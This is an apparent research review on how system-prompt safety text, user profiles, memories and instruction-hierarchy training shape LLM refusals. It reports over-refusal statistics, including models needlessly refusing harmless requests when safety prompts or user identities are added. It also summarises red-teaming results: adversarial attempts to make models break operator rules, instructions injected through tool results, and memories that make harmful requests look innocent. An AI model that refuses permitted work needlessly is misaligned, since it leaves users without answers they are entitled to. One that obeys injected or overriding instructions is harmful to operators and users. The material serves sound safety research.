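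Early test results are poor. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The chatbot consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse in the teen version. The testers also set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and used them to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, but the parent accounts received no alerts. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

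These tests cover the product as a whole, so they can't show which component failed. A missing alert is a fault in the software around the model, and better policy text wouldn't fix it. But the results do show that identifying a user as a teenager isn't enough, because the dieting question from a 15-year-old still gets a bad answer if the rules selected for that age don't work.

### Different treatment for different users

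A model may treat some users worse when its prompt includes information about who they are. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, put one of 31 user identities in the system prompt, covering traits such as religion, race, age and disability. They measured how often the model gave safe replies to harmful requests and how accurately it answered ordinary questions.

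The largest gap came from Llama 3.1 8B. When the system prompt described the user as Hispanic, 62% of its replies to harmful requests were safe, compared with 85% when it described the user as Caucasian. The model also gave more unsafe replies to users described as disabled or Native American.

This result depends heavily on how the prompt was worded. To compare wordings, the team measured how widely the safety scores varied across identities:

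$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\big(f(u)-\mu\big)^2}$$

Here $U$ is the set of identities, $f(u)$ is the percentage of safe replies for identity $u$, and $\mu$ is the average of $f(u)$ over all identities. A spread of 0 means the model was equally safe for every identity.

| Wording in the system prompt | Spread in safety for Llama 3.1 8B (points) |
| --- | --- |
| A request to remember how the user identifies, followed by "Let this guide your answer." | 1.0 |
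| "You are a helpful assistant. I am [identity]." | 1.3 |
| "Given that I am [identity], answer my questions accordingly." | 2.6 |
| "You must tailor your responses to align with my background and experiences." | 5.4 |

The last wording, which follows a sentence naming the user's identity, produced the gap between 62% and 85%. It includes an instruction to tailor replies to the user's background, so the model has to determine how being Hispanic should change its answer to a harmful request. A template that states a fact about the user without such an instruction seems safer. But the pattern isn't entirely consistent, because the wording with the smallest spread also includes an instruction to let the identity guide the answer.

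Adding an identity could also change replies to harmless requests. In one case, a model given no information about the user tried to calculate the profit from renovating and reselling a house. When the prompt identified the user as Muslim, it instead replied that the question promoted illegal activity. Adding an identity made GPT-3.5's replies to harmful requests safer but lowered its accuracy on general knowledge questions, whereas it raised GPT-4o's accuracy. Combining several identities in one prompt gradually increased safety and reduced accuracy as the description got longer.

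One reason to fill in the user's age is that describing the user as a minor usually made replies safer across models. But generally more cautious replies aren't necessarily good advice for a 15-year-old, and the added caution could lead models to needlessly refuse schoolwork questions about war or sex.

Models sometimes confused the user's identity with their own. A model told that the user was physically disabled might begin its reply with "As a physically disabled person, I cannot answer". GPT-3.5 made this mistake in 76.9% of checks when the system prompt was only "I am [identity]", but not when "You are a helpful assistant" came first. An operator that fills slots with personal facts should therefore make clear whom the facts describe.

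Vijjini and colleagues also tried to reduce the differences with policy text. The best of four instructions told Llama 3.1 8B that its "ability to be safe should not depend on the user's identity". The combined spread in safety and accuracy dropped from 3.53 to 1.84, but overall accuracy also fell. Even the smaller spread is an uncertain benefit, because elsewhere the paper reports a combined spread of only 1.98 for the same model with the same basic prompt and no protective instruction. Compared with that figure, the instruction would have reduced the spread very little.

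The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models. More recent tests have examined memories of past conversations, a different kind of personal information.

### Memories that make a harmful request look innocent

Many assistants store facts from earlier conversations and add the relevant ones to later prompts. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) found that even harmless memories can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. In the paper's example, an assistant without memories of the user refuses a dangerous request about fire. When it remembers that the user goes hiking, it takes the request for a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

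The team built a benchmark called PS-Bench to measure this effect. They gave models the conversation histories of ten fictional users, then sent the same harmful requests with and without memories in the prompt. Five memory systems each selected three memories per request. The table gives the harmful-answer rate, with the range across the memory systems:

| Model | Without memories (%) | With memories (%) |
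| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system, with relative increases from 15.8% to 243.7%. Both conditions used the same general instructions, so the memories are the likely cause. Mem0, which stores more abstract memories, had the smallest effect on four of the five models.

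To find out which memories matter, Guo and colleagues wrote extra harmless conversations, each about a single theme such as money trouble, depression or loneliness. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request. For example, a history of money trouble gives the model a sympathetic explanation for a request related to financial crime.

This is a serious problem for profile-based safety because an operator might record that a user is depressed or under financial stress to make the model more careful, but the same fact can make a harmful request seem more understandable. U-SafeBench shows that models often ignore facts that should make them cautious, and PS-Bench shows that they can also draw the wrong conclusion from such facts. A template that includes a sensitive fact should therefore also state what the model should conclude from it. Guo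 and colleagues propose a related fix, in which the system checks whether personal context is making a harmful request look legitimate and has the model reconsider. They report that this effectively reduces the problem.

### Would keeping the facts outside the model help?

An operator could try to avoid these problems by using the profile only to choose a template. If the model receives the same text for a Hispanic user and a Caucasian user, it can't treat them differently because of a label in the prompt. The operator can also inspect the selection rules directly. A rule such as "if under 18, use template B" is much easier to check for unfairness than a model's reaction to the word "teenager".

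But this works only if the personal facts stay out of the rest of the prompt too. Kirk and colleagues note that deployed systems typically personalise replies by adding facts about the user to the system prompt, so a carefully chosen safety template would appear alongside the same memories that caused problems in PS-Bench. The model may also infer a user's age or background from the conversation itself.

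Choosing templates also becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. Ten facts with two values each, such as "has a chronic illness" or "does not", can be combined in 1,024 ways. An operator can't write and test a template for every combination, yet the most vulnerable users in *Safe for Whom?* were those with several problems at once. The system could add a separate rule for each relevant fact, but the rules may conflict.

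One way around this is to have another model write the rules for each user. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PSG-Agent*, describe a system that does this for agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the chat history and extracts a profile, including the user's health, occupation and emotional state.
2. Another model combines the profile with the new request, looks up policy templates from similar cases, and writes safety rules for this user.
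3. Further models check the agent's plan and its final reply against the rules. They can limit the tools it uses, ask for a new plan or edit the reply.

The checks run outside the agent, so the rules can take effect even if the agent's own prompt doesn't include the profile. The team tested the system on about 2,900 requests where the right decision depends on the user. For instance, over-the-counter painkillers are fine for most people with a headache but can be dangerous for someone taking anticoagulants.

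| System, all using GPT-4o | Correct decisions (%) | Risky requests caught (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request only | 61.9 | 24.8 |
| Request and chat history | 61.7 | 24.6 |
| PSG-Agent | 79.7 | 61.6 |

Adding the raw chat history made no difference, while PSG-Agent caught about two and a half times as many risky requests. All three systems wrongly refused about 3% to 4% of acceptable requests, a rate calculated from the published figures.

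These results support turning a profile into explicit rules, but they don't show that keeping the facts from the answering model helped. PSG-Agent has several extra checks that the simpler systems lack, and the comparison doesn't include a version of GPT-4o with an accurate profile and a written rule in its prompt. The study also doesn't compare results between demographic groups. PSG-Agent might have the same bias in another place, because the models that write and enforce its rules read the profile. Choosing rules without a language model requires a fixed criterion, such as an age limit.

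A direct test would send the same requests with no profile, with a template chosen by the profile, and with the user's details filled into the template. It would compare the rates of harmful answers and over-refusal across groups of users. None of the experiments above does this, so the case for choosing the template outside the model rests mostly on reasoning. That case is strongest for a trait such as ethnicity, which an operator rarely needs to make a reply safe, and weaker for a medical condition, because the model may need the details to give useful advice.

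Sometimes the operator can avoid the choice by giving everyone the cautious version. A suggestion to check with a pharmacist before combining medicines barely inconveniences most users, and it protects those whose profile is missing or wrong.

### Wrong profiles and privacy

Profiles inferred from conversations are often wrong. PSG-Agent's profile model was 89% accurate for health and psychological conditions, 73% for facts such as occupation and education, 68% for age, gender and marital status, and 61% for personality and emotional state. GPT-4o wrote the chat histories to reflect the profiles, so real conversations may be harder to interpret.

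If the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, it chooses the wrong template or tells the model the wrong age, and the reply to the dieting question may include a strict calorie limit. If it mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult gets an unhelpful answer. The first error is usually worse, so an operator may want to use the stricter template when the age is uncertain, but then more adults will get restricted answers. PSG-Agent's profile model can mark a fact as unknown and gives each inference a confidence score, which an operator could use to decide when to act on a guess.

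Even an accurate profile may belong to the wrong person. Amazon's system can recognise users by voice, but it may return several possible users with a score for each. On a shared speaker, a parent could get the template meant for a child. People also ask questions on behalf of others, and a healthy adult's profile doesn't help when they ask about their daughter's diet.

Filling a template's slots with profile information creates more copies of personal information. The prompt may go to another company that runs the model, and the design in *Generative Language Models* lets the system store the finished prompt with the conversation. A user's age or illness could then remain in the conversation records even after the user deletes it from their profile. Using the profile only to choose a template exposes less, but the facts still have to be collected, and a record of which template was used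 can reveal them. *Generative Language Models* says that such systems would typically process user information only with permission and in line with the law.

In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, participants also viewed methods that ask users for their preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. For the dieting question, the assistant could ask the user's age and whether they have any health conditions. Some users will lie or refuse to answer, but the others will know what information the assistant is using and can correct it.

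## How the text acts on the model, and when it fails to hold

A language model receives policy text and the user's request as tokens, all processed by the same network. The markers around the system turn are also tokens, so they can show where the operator's words begin and end but can't force the model to obey them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* explains that models learn to prioritize the system prompt during training, and that no program enforces this priority. A model therefore gives the operator priority only as reliably as it has learned to, whereas an operating system can block an ordinary program from protected files every time.

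Some chat formats hardly mark the operator's text. The published format for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without a marker. R1 did badly on many of the paper's tests. After extra training on system prompts, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters beat it on every one.

### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models on an explicit order of priority. In OpenAI's current version, system messages come first, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's, and finally text from tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let $S_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of source $i$, counting from the top, and let $R_i$ be the replies still permitted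 once the model has taken the first $i$ sources into account. $R_0$ contains every possible reply. Then

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i \ \text{ if some reply is in both sets,} \qquad R_i = R_{i-1} \ \text{ if none is.}$$

Each source of instructions narrows the replies the model may give, and the model ignores an instruction that would rule out every remaining reply. If the operator requires English and the user asks for a poem, the model writes a poem in English. If the user asks for Spanish, no reply can satisfy both, so the model replies in English.

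This works well for precise rules, but it's harder to say which replies "be respectful" permits. The formula also allows some things that Wallace's team wanted models to decline. They counted a physics question to a car-sales bot as a conflict, although "you are a car salesman bot" doesn't strictly rule out an answer.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, spread its parts over different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to reply as if the lower-ranking instruction weren't there, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also got worse at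 answering harmless requests in two tests where the requests were written to look like attacks. Writing the ranking into the system prompt without the training worked much less well.

OpenAI's newer method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens those that score well. Each task in IH-Challenge has an easy rule, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, and a short program checks the reply. Another model writes messages that try to make the first one break the rule, and it adapts as the first one improves. The rules are easy on purpose, so that a failure reflects the wrong priority and not a lack of ability. (*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also avoids relying on a judge's opinion. It runs two competing text-processing instructions as programs to produce a right reply and a wrong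 one.)

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. When 127 paid testers kept revising their attacks, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. A second check on the replies reduced the 11.7% to 7.1%.

Guo and colleagues' training left out attempts to extract harmful help, because a simple program can't grade them. The most important result for policy text is that the training still reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when they put a safety policy in the system prompt, without making the model less helpful. The model seems to have become better at following operators' rules in general.

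Training lowered the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%. The training set also had to include harmless requests that look forbidden. Without them, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

Training can also make older prompting techniques obsolete. Repeating the operator's instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With the trained model, most such additions improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some lowered robustness.

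### When the operator and the user disagree

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, found that most models handled conflicts between instructions badly before this kind of training spread. They gave 13 models the same tasks with all instructions in one message, with instructions at different levels that agreed, and with instructions at different levels that conflicted. In one conflict, the operator asks for the verbs in a passage, but the user's text includes a request for a translation into Spanish.

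Between the first form and the third, GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 to 70.0, Claude 3 Sonnet's from 85.9 to 30.7, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 92.3 to 14.0. In most failures, the model followed only the lower-ranking instruction. Claude sometimes combined the two instructions by listing the verbs in Spanish. Stating the order of priority in the system prompt raised Llama's score only to 17.1. Models also tended to favour the more strictly worded instruction, regardless of who gave it.

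These results don't separate the effect of the system turn from the effect of coming first. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, designed a test that does. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules about style and format, such as replying in English or in Spanish, and gave them to eight open models under four conditions:

| Condition | System prompt | User's message |
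| --- | --- | --- |
| A | One rule | Task only |
| B | None | One rule and the task |
| C | One rule | The opposing rule and the task |
| D | None | Both rules and the task |

Every model followed the rule at least 94% of the time in conditions A and B, so the rules themselves were easy to follow. In condition C, models followed the operator in anywhere from 10% of replies, for Llama 3.1 8B, to 96%.

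Condition D resembles a system that puts a filled template before the user's words in the same turn. Comparing it with condition C shows the effect of using the system turn instead. The system turn improved results by 45 points for Gemma 4 31B and by about 20 for two smaller models, but worsened them by 15 to 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. It made almost no difference to the other two models, one of which was Gemma 3 27B, whose chat format has no separate system role. The system turn therefore may not be the strongest place for a rule, at least with small or older open models.

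Newer models do much better on average. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a system prompt and a single user message. The models followed the operator's rule 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, while Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%.

How well models follow a rule depends heavily on the kind of rule. They followed rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but followed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. They also did slightly worse when a request broke a rule indirectly than when the user openly asked them to break it.

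McCauley and colleagues also tried three versions of the same rules. The first stated the rules plainly. The second added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override them, and the third also prescribed the exact refusal to give.

| Model | Plain rule followed (%) | Reinforced rule followed (%) | Reinforced rule and scripted refusal followed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
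| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Average of 32 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |

The drop in the last column is partly due to the scoring, which counted a model as failing if it kept the rule but declined in its own words. The large gain in the middle column seems to contradict IHEval, where a paragraph about priorities had almost no effect. One possible reason is that IHEval's paragraph ranked the sources in general terms, whereas these clauses protect a particular rule. Training may also have made newer models more responsive to such text.

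A model that keeps to the operator's rules when users push against them may still follow instructions hidden in material it reads. Grok 4.20 kept to the operator's rules 92.7% of the time but resisted instructions in tool results only 61.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them. This matters for any operator whose assistant searches the web.

Nearly all the requests in IH-Benchmark are harmless apart from breaking a rule, so the results don't show how often a safety policy stops a model from giving dangerous help. The 12 models with detailed results also don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

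### Long conversations and long lists of rules

A rule in the system prompt has to hold for the whole conversation. Zhang's team tested this with formatting rules and averaged the scores of six models. The average was 83.5 with no earlier exchange and 79.6 after one that respected the rule, although GPT-4o's score did not change. The average fell to 68.9 and then 59.5 as more of the earlier exchange conflicted with the rule. It fell to 17.7 when the latest message also conflicted with it.

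When the rule was in the latest user message, the average was 84.2 despite a conflicting earlier turn, which suggests a remedy. Models tend to follow the most recent instruction, so in a long conversation they are more likely to follow policy text placed next to the current request. Amazon's per-request templates would benefit from this, as would the reminder that Anthropic adds to long conversations. The results for GPT-5-Mini suggest that such repetition helps less in models with strong hierarchy training.

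Adding turns to a conversation can make a model less likely to follow its system prompt. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, a small Llama model strayed from its system prompt more often as the number of turns spent on unrelated tasks grew. Putting the same material in a single message was generally less distracting, and adding more of it did not have the same effect.

There is less evidence for newer models, and IH-Benchmark uses only one user turn. Guo and colleagues also included multi-turn conversations in which people had tried to create conflicts between instructions. GPT-5-Mini correctly resolved 84% of the conflicts between system and user instructions before the extra training and 95% after it, but these figures aren't broken down by conversation length.

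Models struggle to follow long lists of rules even when nobody is trying to break them. *A Closer Look* added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a real adventure game, each requiring certain text under certain conditions. GPT-4o, o3-mini and three other models could handle a few rules, but their pass rates all approached zero as the number of rules grew. The reasoning model o3-mini held up better than GPT-4o. Adding a list of banned words to other prompts also made those prompts noticeably harder to follow.

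Small error rates add up as a prompt gains rules. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it follows all of 5 rules 77% of the time and all of 20 rules only 36% of the time. Real prompts collected from two public libraries of custom assistants contained 5.1 testable rules on average, and some had far more.

All five models in the adventure-game test date from early 2025 or before, and current ones can probably handle longer lists. In IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini learned to follow combinations of two to six simple rules almost perfectly during training. Still, the pattern is a reason to use conditional templates instead of one long safety prompt, because a system that inserts two relevant rules gives the model fewer chances to fail than one that always includes twenty.

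### What a safety prompt changes inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's representation. Researchers can compare the representations of the same request with and without policy text.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues studied how safety prompts affect the internal representations of requests in open chat models. They found that the models could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones without a safety prompt. Adding one typically moved the representations of both kinds in a direction associated with refusal. This would explain why a prompt that stops harmful answers also causes needless refusals, and it fits the later finding that safety prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses. They proposed optimising the prompt's numerical representation so that harmful requests move towards refusal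 and harmless ones move away from it.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared many kinds of system prompt across 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold a layer's representations of the tokens without a system prompt, with one row per token, and let $Y$ hold the representations of the same tokens with a system prompt. After subtracting each column's average,

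$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tokens relate to one another in the same way in both cases, and 0 means that the two patterns have nothing in common. Usama and Chang averaged the result over 100 questions and counted a layer as altered if the average fell below 0.95. A prompt's "penetration" is the share of layers it alters:

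$$\mathrm{Pen}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}\big[\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}^{(\ell)}(s,s_0) < 0.95\big]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $s$ is the prompt, and $s_0$ is the condition without one. The averages for the 14 smaller models were as follows:

| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers altered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor who speaks in verse | 50.3 |
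| Format | Bullet points only | 44.5 |
| Subject | A cardiologist | 26.2 |
| Safety | Never provide harmful or illegal information | 7.3 |
| Near-empty | "You are an AI." | 4.9 |

The gap persisted in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, personas altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. The researchers also tried a permissive instruction that told the model it had no restrictions. It changed the layers in almost the same pattern as the restrictive prompts did, with an average correlation of 0.997.

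Safety prompts did register in the models' representations, despite the low figure for them. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the representations at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Usama and Chang conclude that models detect safety instructions but do not act on them deeply, and suggest that this is why attackers can get past safety prompts.

### Why the low figure proves little

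The paper doesn't describe testing harmful requests or counting refusals. Its 100 questions covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. A Shakespearean persona changes the right answer to all of these, while a rule against illegal information should change almost none. Low penetration on such questions could even be a good sign. Dherin's team at Google searched for safety instructions that have almost no effect on harmless requests.

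The causal test has the same problem. Usama and Chang replaced the representations at the five most altered layers with those from a run without a system prompt, then did the same for the five least altered. Replacing those at the most altered layers changed the replies more in 16 of the 17 models. But the test used ten Python programming tasks and measured how much of each reply looked like code, so it shows that these layers affect the format of an answer, not what makes a model refuse.

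CKA is also poorly suited to detecting the kind of change that Zheng's team described. Suppose a safety prompt adds the same vector $v$ to the representation of every token, so that each row of $Y$ equals the matching row of $X$ plus $v$. CKA subtracts the column averages, which removes $v$, so it equals exactly 1 however large the shift is. A real prompt wouldn't shift every token equally, so CKA would detect some change, but it could still miss most of a general shift towards refusal. Usama and Chang prove that CKA reacts very little to small changes, and they suggest that refusing may require a change in only one direction.

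The match between restrictive and permissive prompts is weaker evidence than it looks for a similar reason. CKA reflects how much the representations changed, without showing which way they moved. Two instructions that push a model in opposite directions can leave the same profile. (The permissive prompt is also one of the four "safety" prompts behind the 7.3%, though all four had low scores.)

Behavioural evidence suggests otherwise. Mistral's small model refused far more of XSTest's unsafe questions when given the company's default safety prompt, so it clearly acted on the text when it was relevant. The study does show that personas and formats change how models process ordinary questions far more than safety rules do. To test the stronger claim, researchers could run XSTest's safe and unsafe questions with and without a safety prompt, then compare the internal changes with the refusals.

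### Where the choice of side shows

Balp-Straffon and colleagues did examine models' internal representations during real conflicts. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a layer's representations, to predict whether the reply would follow the operator or the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, they applied three types of probe to the last token before the reply. These did best at layers 14, 20 and 26 of the model's 32, with accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97% respectively. Probes could therefore predict the outcome from the middle of the network onwards.

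A classifier given only the two rules, their wording and which side gave each one reached 80% accuracy, because some rules nearly always win. That makes 80% a better baseline than the 50% expected from random guessing. The best probe scored 17 points higher than this classifier.

Probes also reached 95% on Qwen2.5 7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b. These results are less impressive because the best readings came from the last token of Qwen's finished reply and the first token of gpt-oss's reply, after the model had started to carry out its choice. In both models, probes trained on one category of rule did little better than chance on other categories, which counts against a single internal signal for who is in charge.

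It is easier to detect whether the model will follow the operator than to change the outcome. For four of the conflicts, the team averaged the directions that separate the two outcomes at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and added the result to the model's representations as it wrote. Among intelligible replies, the share that followed the operator rose from 13.2% to 53%. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 15.6%. Some of the successful replies were also worse. One began with "Hello", as the operator required, then said that it couldn't engage in conversation before giving a shortened explanation of photosynthesis.

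So Llama 3.1 8B usually follows the user's instruction even though the network carries information about the conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a similar failure with safety rules, in which the model gives an unsafe user request too much internal weight and follows it. Balp-Straffon's team used only style and format rules, and they leave open whether safety conflicts work the same way. They may well differ, because models also learn to refuse dangerous requests in safety training, whereas nothing in their training favours "Hello" over "Greetings".

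## Effects on harmful answers

When a model refuses more harmful requests after an operator adds policy text, it may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just more likely to refuse any request. In the second case, users lose good answers, and the harmful-answer rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

In 2023, Xie and colleagues tested self-reminders, an early technique that wrapped each user's message in text reminding ChatGPT to respond responsibly. The success rate of attacks that disguise harmful requests fell from 67.2% to 19.3%. A model that refused more messages of every kind could also show a drop this large. XSTest, from the same year, also includes harmless questions, so its results can help show whether a model is refusing harmful requests specifically or refusing more of everything.

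### Measuring the two changes separately

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as eyewitness identification, gives each change its own number. The hit rate $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which is the over-refusal rate under another name. Discriminability and the refusal criterion are then

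$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(FA)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1.

The formulas assume that the model registers some level of danger in each request and refuses when that level passes a threshold. The levels for harmless requests form one bell curve, and those for harmful requests form another of equal width, higher up the scale. Discriminability is the distance between the centres of the two curves. If it is 0, the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. At $c = 0$, the model answers harmful requests at the same rate as it refuses harmless ones, and when $c$ is positive, it answers harmful requests at the higher rate. Lowering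 $c$ makes the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests.

Applying these formulas to the full refusals that Röttger's team counted on XSTest in 2023 gives the following values:

| Model | Safety prompt | H (%) | FA (%) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B chat | none | 97.5 | 14 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | default | 99.5 | 38 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | none | 23.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
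| Mistral 7B Instruct | default | 87.5 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Llama 2's safety prompt lowered the model's criterion for refusing but barely changed its discriminability (d′), while Mistral's prompt changed both. The size of Mistral's gain in d′ is uncertain because the model refused only two harmless questions without the prompt. However, counting partial refusals as well gives a similar rise, from 1.8 to 2.7.

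Mistral's model had little built-in caution. It may already have been able to recognise many of the harmful questions but have refused them only when the prompt included instructions to do so. Discriminability is measured from refusals alone, so a model that recognises harmful questions but answers them anyway gets a low score.

### Seventy-two system prompts on thirteen models

Two models and two prompts are too few to show what usually happens. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth tested 72 system prompts of eight kinds on 13 models. "Answer" prompts tell the model to help directly when it can, and "refuse" prompts tell it to put preventing harm first. Four other kinds tell it to clarify unclear requests, rely on sufficient evidence, offer safe alternatives, or respect the instruction hierarchy.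 The last two kinds tell it to treat quoted text as material rather than as commands.

Each kind of prompt had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. One vague "refuse" prompt was "Be safety-first when responding." The explicit level described the requests to refuse and forbade operational details. The third level added fallback instructions, such as to still summarise or translate harmful text and to ask a question if the user's intent was unclear.

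Ten open models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. The criterion (c) averaged 0.553 with "answer" prompts and 0.302 with "refuse" prompts, and the difference went in the same direction in all 13 models. The kind of prompt affected discriminability (d′) much less, with averages ranging from 2.25 for "evidence" prompts to 2.46 for "answer" prompts. After allowing for the model and the level of clarity, the kind of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% in d′.

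Turning the formulas around shows what this means for users:

$$z(H) = \tfrac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(FA) = -\tfrac{d'}{2} - c$$

At a d′ of 2.36, a typical value in the study, the "answer" criterion of 0.553 gives a $z(H)$ of 1.18 − 0.553 = 0.627, so the model refuses about 73% of harmful requests. $z(FA)$ is −1.733, so it also refuses about 4% of harmless ones. With the "refuse" criterion of 0.302, the same steps give about 81% and 7%, so the model refuses about 8 more of every 100 harmful requests and about 3 more of every 100 harmless ones.

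Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often users ask for something harmful. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the change stops about 8 harmful answers and adds about 270 needless refusals. Most real requests look much less alarming than those in XSTest, so there would be fewer needless refusals in practice, but they could still outweigh the benefit for an operator whose users rarely ask for anything dangerous.

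Higher discriminability (d′) can reduce both kinds of error at once. At a criterion of 0.553, moving from the lowest d′ for any kind of prompt to the highest would raise refusals of harmful requests from 72% to 75% and lower refusals of harmless ones from about 5% to 4%. Part of this small gain may come from the scoring, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals as hits. If a prompt leads a model to ask a clarifying question instead of refusing a harmful request, the response counts as a miss, even though it gives no harmful help.

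The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had a d′ of 1.79 and Gemma 4 31B had 3.02. At the same criterion of 0.435, Llama would refuse 68% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones, while Gemma would refuse 86% and 3%. No kind of prompt produced nearly as large an improvement.

### Clearer wording

An operator might expect a precise instruction to produce more precise refusals than a vague one. On average it didn't. The last two columns below come from the formulas above:

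| Wording | c | d′ | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 | 75 | 4.6 |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 | 77 | 5.4 |
| Explicit with fallback | 0.363 | 2.41 | 80 | 5.8 |

The differences in d′ are small enough to be chance, while the fall in c appeared in 12 of the 13 models.

However, models may have refused more because the longer prompts mentioned refusal, rather than because the instructions were clearer. None of the vague prompts mentions refusing or declining, even the "refuse" ones. With the fallback, seven of the eight kinds of prompt mention it in at least one wording, including the "answer" prompts, which then tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. The result is also weak evidence about fallbacks in general, since these ones direct the model to a clarifying question, a safe alternative or a refusal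 depending on the prompt.

### How far to trust these figures

The evidence on frontier models is limited because, to save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each in this analysis. Only 8 of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models are harmful, so Gemini's d′ of 4.08 and Claude's 2.88 can't be used to rank the two. The evidence is stronger for the main pattern, that the kind of prompt affected c more than d′. This held for the ten open models on the full set and again on the 28 shared requests.

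An automated judge, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, labelled the replies without seeing the requests. A human rater labelled 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with the judge on 72 of them (68.6%). Most of the disagreement was over replies that the rater labelled as offering a safe alternative, and the judge gave only 5 of those 27 the same label. Calculating d′ and c only requires separating refusals from all other replies. The judge did better at this, matching 18 of the rater's 21 refusals. One rater isn't enough to establish how accurate the judge is, and nobody checked its labels for the ten open models that produced most of the data.

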